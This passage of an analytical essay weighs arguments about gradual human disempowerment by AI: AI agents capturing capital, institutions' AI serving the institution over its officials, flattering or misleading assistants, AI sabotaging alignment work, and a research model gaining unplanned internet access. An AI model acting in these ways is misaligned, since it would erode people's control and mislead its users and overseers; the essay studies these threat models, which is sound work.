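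Kulveit objects to such schemes because property rights also depend on the state. Davidson replies that they already do today. That is true, but today's workers can also withhold their labour, while investors without jobs would have only a legal claim to rely on.

### Who would own the machines?

Davidson also doubts that people as a whole would lose economic power. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, with 60 going to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. After complete automation it produces 1,000, all of which goes to the owners. If people own all the capital, they still receive all the income, which is now ten times as large.

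People don't receive capital income equally. Suppose an economy has 100 people who each earn 0.6 in wages, and ten of them own all the capital. Before automation, each owner receives 4.6 from wages and capital. If automation eliminates wages and raises total income from 100 to 1,000, each owner receives 100 and the other ninety people receive nothing. A 6% tax on the owners' new income would replace every lost wage, but the ninety would have little leverage to demand it.

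This is power concentration, in which a few people keep or gain control while most lose it. Davidson considers it a serious risk. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The inequality could also last. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, all fortunes will grow at the same rate and today's gaps will become permanent.

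Everyone loses power only if ownership or real control passes from people to AI. Duvenaud compares today's owners to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs, yet most of them missed out on the new wealth. The comparison holds only if today's owners also fail to invest in the new sources of wealth, even with AI advice. The law could keep them from investing. Someone replying to Davidson noted that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

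But the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were people, and so were the shareholders of those AI companies. The comparison therefore suggests that wealth could shift to different people. It suggests that all people could lose power only if AI systems take the industrialists' place. Duvenaud conceded that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting a small income from the machine economy forever.

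Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes how AI systems might become owners. Investors can't predict exactly how much a new business will earn, so they can't capture all of its gains. If independent AI agents keep even 1% of the value in each round of investment, they can reinvest it, and the human share shrinks each time. After *n* rounds people hold 0.99^*n* of the total, which is half after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. Millidge thinks existing owners usually capture less than half of new value, and at that rate their share would fall below 1% in seven rounds. People could still get richer, because if AI agents kept 1% and the economy grew 10% per round, human income would grow by 8.9%.

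This calculation assumes that AI agents can keep property and that no wealth flows back to people. If a state took 10% of the AI-owned share each round and gave it to people, the human share would settle at about 91% under a 1% leak. Davidson thinks people could easily tax AI income at more than 50%. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that are independent of their owners, although he worries that firms might give them more and more autonomy. A commenter on his essay argued that people with competitive and well-aligned AI would keep most of the capital. In the commenter's view, aristocrats would have kept most of it too if a matching share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them.

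AI could also take control without owning anything, by deciding how its owners' money is spent. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the monarch's name although the monarch now has very little say in how the government spends it. Millidge makes a similar point about shareholders, who often have little control over their companies' managers. This argument assumes that owners can't or won't correct the systems acting for them. Davidson thinks owners would lose control this way only if the AI were fairly severely misaligned, since a faithful AI would tell its owner what was happening and follow new instructions.

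Kulveit answered that a large institution's AI would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. If a government's AI served the state as a whole, officials would end up approving decisions they hadn't really made. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which is a case of power concentration. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's argument works only if the institution's actual incentives override those goals, and competition between states is the most likely reason they would.

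People might lose control before AI runs anything by itself. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. The work of those teams could displace work that people did alone if it was cheaper or faster, even if it reflected human values poorly. Team members would keep their jobs and pay, so the change would not show up in employment figures or labour's share of income.

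## Could people notice the process and reverse it?

Most critics of the slow-catastrophe accounts start from the premise that AI systems able to run an economy should also be able to tell people that they are losing control of it. These critics accept that competition and dependence tend to weaken human control, but they expect somebody with honest AI advice to act in time.

### Would governments act on a warning?

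Carl Shulman argued in 2021, in the comments under Critch's post, that governments could notice the process and stop it. He assumed only that a government's own AI wouldn't blatantly lie to it about a coming extermination. That AI would tell leaders what unregulated competition was likely to do, including to them. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force everyone else to slow down, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons. Shulman expected them to treat the danger like nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, rather than like climate change. His main exception was a case where AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could block them.

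Critch answered with the estimates given earlier, in which extinction through a race to the bottom was more likely than a takeover by a single power. Elsewhere in the thread, he explained why leaders might never reach the moment of decision. In his example, two countries, A and B, both intend to protect human values. A business culture that places more weight on efficiency develops in A, through steps too small to prompt the two governments to meet. A's automated companies pull ahead. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders can no longer suppress the new culture, so B lets its own version grow.

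The story works only if the advisers are poor forecasters, because good ones would say early on where the trend was heading. But leaders can hear a correct forecast and carry on. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite having aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He expected reasonably good alignment to remove most of the danger.

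Replying to similar criticism in 2025, David Duvenaud called it a good objection and said the main question was how difficult coordination would be. People may be fine if it is easy, but if it is hard, they could be disempowered even though they see it coming.

The difficulty of coordinating depends partly on what people are trying to agree on. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that limiting the use of AI is much harder than pausing its development. Shulman's few governments might agree to stop training new models, but every company and ministry that could gain by ignoring a limit on use would have to follow it. Requiring a person to approve important decisions might achieve little, because the approver might not understand the decisions and might expect to lose their job for slowing things down.

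AI could also make agreements easier to reach. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that the leading companies and states are few and deal with each other repeatedly, which favors stable cooperation. But he adds that before one country's AI could trust a promise from another's, it might need to inspect that system's code and training data. The second country would refuse for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets, and it couldn't rule this out without first inspecting that AI.

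A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought corrigible AI would solve the whole problem. The commenter used the term for AI that works as an extension of its user, like prosthetic legs, and compared other AI to a sedan chair that carries its passenger. People with corrigible AI would become more capable themselves, the commenter argued, so nobody would outcompete them. The commenter admitted that this kind of AI was still only a concept.

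A co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to make an irrevocable threat. A state with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a hidden trap. The co-author was uncertain whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. The experiments with groups of agents give mixed evidence, since agents reached truces in one but matched each other's prices at customers' expense in another.

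### Would powerful people protect themselves?

Ryan Greenblatt thought the argument did not depend on coordination. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power, so they would ask AI systems what would happen to them under different ways of running a company or a government, and reject any that would leave them powerless. Greenblatt found it hard to believe that very powerful people would not ask until their own organisations had already deceived them. He added that corruption and coercion are wasteful but mostly move power between people rather than to machines.

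Kulveit doubted that leaders are this independent. He thought chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them, in return for status and money, and mostly without noticing the exchange. He also told Davidson that AI would serve these institutions as well. He imagined someone asking an honest AI whether people are losing control. The AI confirms that they are and says that only a massive reform of government would help. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the state, because government systems are monitoring it, so it offers mental health tips instead.

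In this example the warning arrives too late to be useful. Greenblatt's argument therefore holds only if leaders ask early, before their institutions control the advisers, and recognise a loss of power while they can still resist it. History gives some support for the second condition. Kulveit used the British monarchy as an example, and a commenter under Davidson's post replied that the kings did notice what was happening. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The commenter concluded that the history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual slide. It also shows that rulers can notice a loss of power, resist it and still lose.

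Another commenter objected that leaders wouldn't have time to consult. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for people to think will lose to one that doesn't, much as Critch's boards fell behind until they dropped their check-ins. Greenblatt replied that he didn't expect people to approve each decision, and that a leader could let a loyal AI run everything and still ask it where things were heading. This answers the objection about delay, since asking one question takes little time. But the AI might truthfully answer that the leader can keep control only by slowing the organisation down, which would again put it at a disadvantage against faster competitors.

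Greenblatt's argument is reassuring only for people who already have power. It is fully compatible with power concentration, and he considered AI-assisted power grabs a serious concern. Whether people count power concentration as gradual disempowerment also explains some of the spread in their probabilities. One commenter put the chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy at about 40%, compared with about 10% for a direct takeover by a scheming AI once developers had taken precautions. Davidson, whose much lower estimate was given earlier, counts power concentration separately, so the two could give very different numbers for "gradual disempowerment" even if they agreed about most of the future.

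Critics of the theory have also asked for a scenario that ends with nobody in charge. One asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. To answer, the theory's proponents have to explain why voters and leaders would ignore a true and useful message.

### Would people listen?

Steven Byrnes suggested an explanation he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that satisfies people's preferences doesn't supply wisdom they lack. Someone may want to be safe in twenty years, but also want to avoid conflict today and keep a comfortable belief. These wishes can contradict each other, so a person can end up miserable or dead even if an AI follows their preferences as well as possible. Byrnes thought Christiano was too quick to treat a terrible outcome as proof that the AI was misaligned.

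Developers could instead build AI that favours the wishes people would endorse after reflection. But that AI would deliberately change its users' minds, guided by the developers' idea of wisdom. Byrnes argued both sides at length and didn't settle on either.

According to one reply, it may not matter if many people ignore good advice, because those who listen would keep their influence. Even if only 1% of people listened, humanity would suffer a single large loss, perhaps a hundredfold, rather than a total one. This reasoning works for wealth, which each person can protect separately, but not for a treaty that half the governments refuse to join. One example in the discussion came from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. If half of the officials ask their AI how to avoid outlawing tests, and the other half ask how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment, testing may still end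 up illegal.

Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own position, and it rests on a similar weakness. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Developers stop offering AI that is truthful about topics that make them look bad, and come to believe their own assurances. A minority keeps honest systems, but everyone else takes the minority's warnings as insults. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thought it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects, and the developers' own staff would want honest answers.

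*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence on how people respond to misleading AI. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Douglas, also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". The team used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments or take over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

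Those rates measure the potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that a user had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. People who had sent messages drafted by the AI often regretted it, and some said the words weren't really theirs, but most of those who had adopted a false belief went on believing it.

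User ratings showed the same pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also gave above-average ratings when they had adopted a false belief, but much lower ones when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. People seem to notice a bad result more easily than a false belief. A company that relied on ratings to find such problems would miss many of the conversations that mattered most. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

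This modestly supports Byrnes. The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show what users did afterwards unless they came back and mentioned it. Many of the most affected users were also alone and in distress, whereas a government minister has rival advisers, a press and an opposition. The low rates suggest that ordinary use of AI leaves most people's judgment intact.

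### Is there time to fix it?

Davidson argues that researchers can study a slow failure as it develops and use better AI to respond, whereas a sudden takeover leaves no time to learn from mistakes. If the situation became desperate, everyone would have a strong reason to help. He concludes that much of the work on slow failures can wait.

He also doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long. People would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the systems were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would make the next better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would be the familiar one of AI seeking power. Gradual disempowerment would require AI to stay between these two cases for years.

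Davidson admits that the middle could last. Alignment might get harder as AI takes on more complex work, and a drifting society might spend less and less on the problem. Researchers who train AI to improve alignment also need a score to train it on, and that score may be a proxy, as it was for the police auditor. In a February 2025 essay, Kulveit compared answers of this general kind to a shell game, in which each solution moves the hard part of the problem somewhere else.

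Waiting is also risky if people lose the ability to correct the system before they need to. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions will keep spending on visible crises and neglect slower dangers. In this account, experts in prevention will leave or move to emergency work, officials will hand more decisions to AI, and eventually nobody will be able to challenge those decisions. A formal right to object could make things worse by making the system look accountable while almost every objection fails.

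Sahoo turns this into a simple model. Let *C* be people's capacity to question and change AI decisions, and *D* the share of decisions they delegate. Each year,

*C* (next year) = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09),

where the 0.09 applies only if the capacity goes unused. With everything delegated and no practice, people lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year, and less than half is left after four years. In Sahoo's simulation, capacity passes a point of no return after about 18 years. Appeal procedures and minimum spending rules delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for prevention to about 38. Other plausible decay rates move the unprotected date to anywhere between 8 and 50 years.

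The equation has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Irreversibility is therefore an assumption of the model. If institutions restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, capacity under full delegation would settle at about 23% of its original level. If they restored 17%, it would settle at half. As with Critch's compounding errors, the outcome depends on the rate of repair, and nothing in the model justifies setting that rate to zero.

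Sahoo cites US federal spending as evidence that repair doesn't happen. Spending on prevention reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. But the paper also gives these sums as 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which would put the whole budget at about $175 billion. The actual budget is trillions of dollars. Even correct figures would show only that governments neglect prevention, which they did long before they could delegate to AI.

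Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios leave out people fighting back, and Sahoo's account of decaying institutions leaves them out too. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects similar conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it displaces. He adds that fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which could redirect or stop its development. He calls this a "social singularity".

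Resistance doesn't guarantee correction, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Mowshowitz stresses that strikes and revolts both lose their force once the system can do without people. So Jedlička's objection is strongest in the early stages, when people still have leverage but may not yet agree that anything is wrong.

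Two decisions by AI companies in 2026 show what correction can look like in practice. OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This shows that a leading company can stop when something specific goes wrong, but the pause was short and followed a clear incident, and the slow accounts describe a process that may never produce one. In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Such commitments bind a company whatever its rivals do, so Critch's theory would predict that they are hard to keep. This single decision is weak evidence for the theory, though, because a company can abandon a promise for many reasons. Both decisions concerned AI development, and neither tested whether people could take back work or authority they had already handed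 over.

That ability separates ordinary dependence from permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, since people may still have real decision rights, alternatives to the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. People could lose the chance to use these long before any visible disaster. Mowshowitz quotes an AI researcher known as Davidad, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away but extinction ten to twenty, partly because robotics is difficult. Mowshowitz found this plausible and wouldn't rule out that control had already been irrecoverably lost. These dates are guesses, but if the gap is anything like that long, people who wait for obvious harm could act too late.
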